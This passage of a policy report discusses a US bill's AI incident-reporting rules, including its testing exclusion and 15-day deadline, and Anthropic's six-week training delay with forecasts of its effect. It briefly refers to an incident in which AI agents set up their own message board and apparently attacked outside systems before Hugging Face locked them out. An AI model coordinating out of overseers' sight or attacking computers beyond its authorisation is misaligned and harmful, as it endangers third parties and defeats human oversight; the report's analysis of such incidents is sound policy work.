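Officials could close this second gap without Congress, because the bill tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The bill gives the Secretary no such power over the definition of an incident. The exclusion for testing is useful because developers should try to provoke bad behaviour, and they would do so less if each success could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep that benefit by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. An unauthorised attack on an outside computer would then count as an incident, even if it began during a test.

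Even with that change, the bill might have been too slow. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only five days passed between the agents setting up their message board and Hugging Face locking them out. An emergency order could have stopped a second attack, but probably not the first.

### Six weeks at one company

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had triggered the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

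Nobody outside the company can easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic never published the original November date and alone decides when the work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Securities law therefore made Anthropic's claim more believable than its safety policy could.

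The six-week delay may make little difference to when dangerous systems arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, though the project thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because only one training run has to wait, while researchers keep improving their methods. The estimate does not measure whether the extra time makes the next model safer or harder to steal, which was the company's stated aim.

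Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore be giving up a noticeable part of its lead for a very small delay to the industry.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland predicts that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, the AI Futures Project expects it would delay full automation by about two months. Such a law would also bind every leading American developer, so none would lose ground to another by complying.
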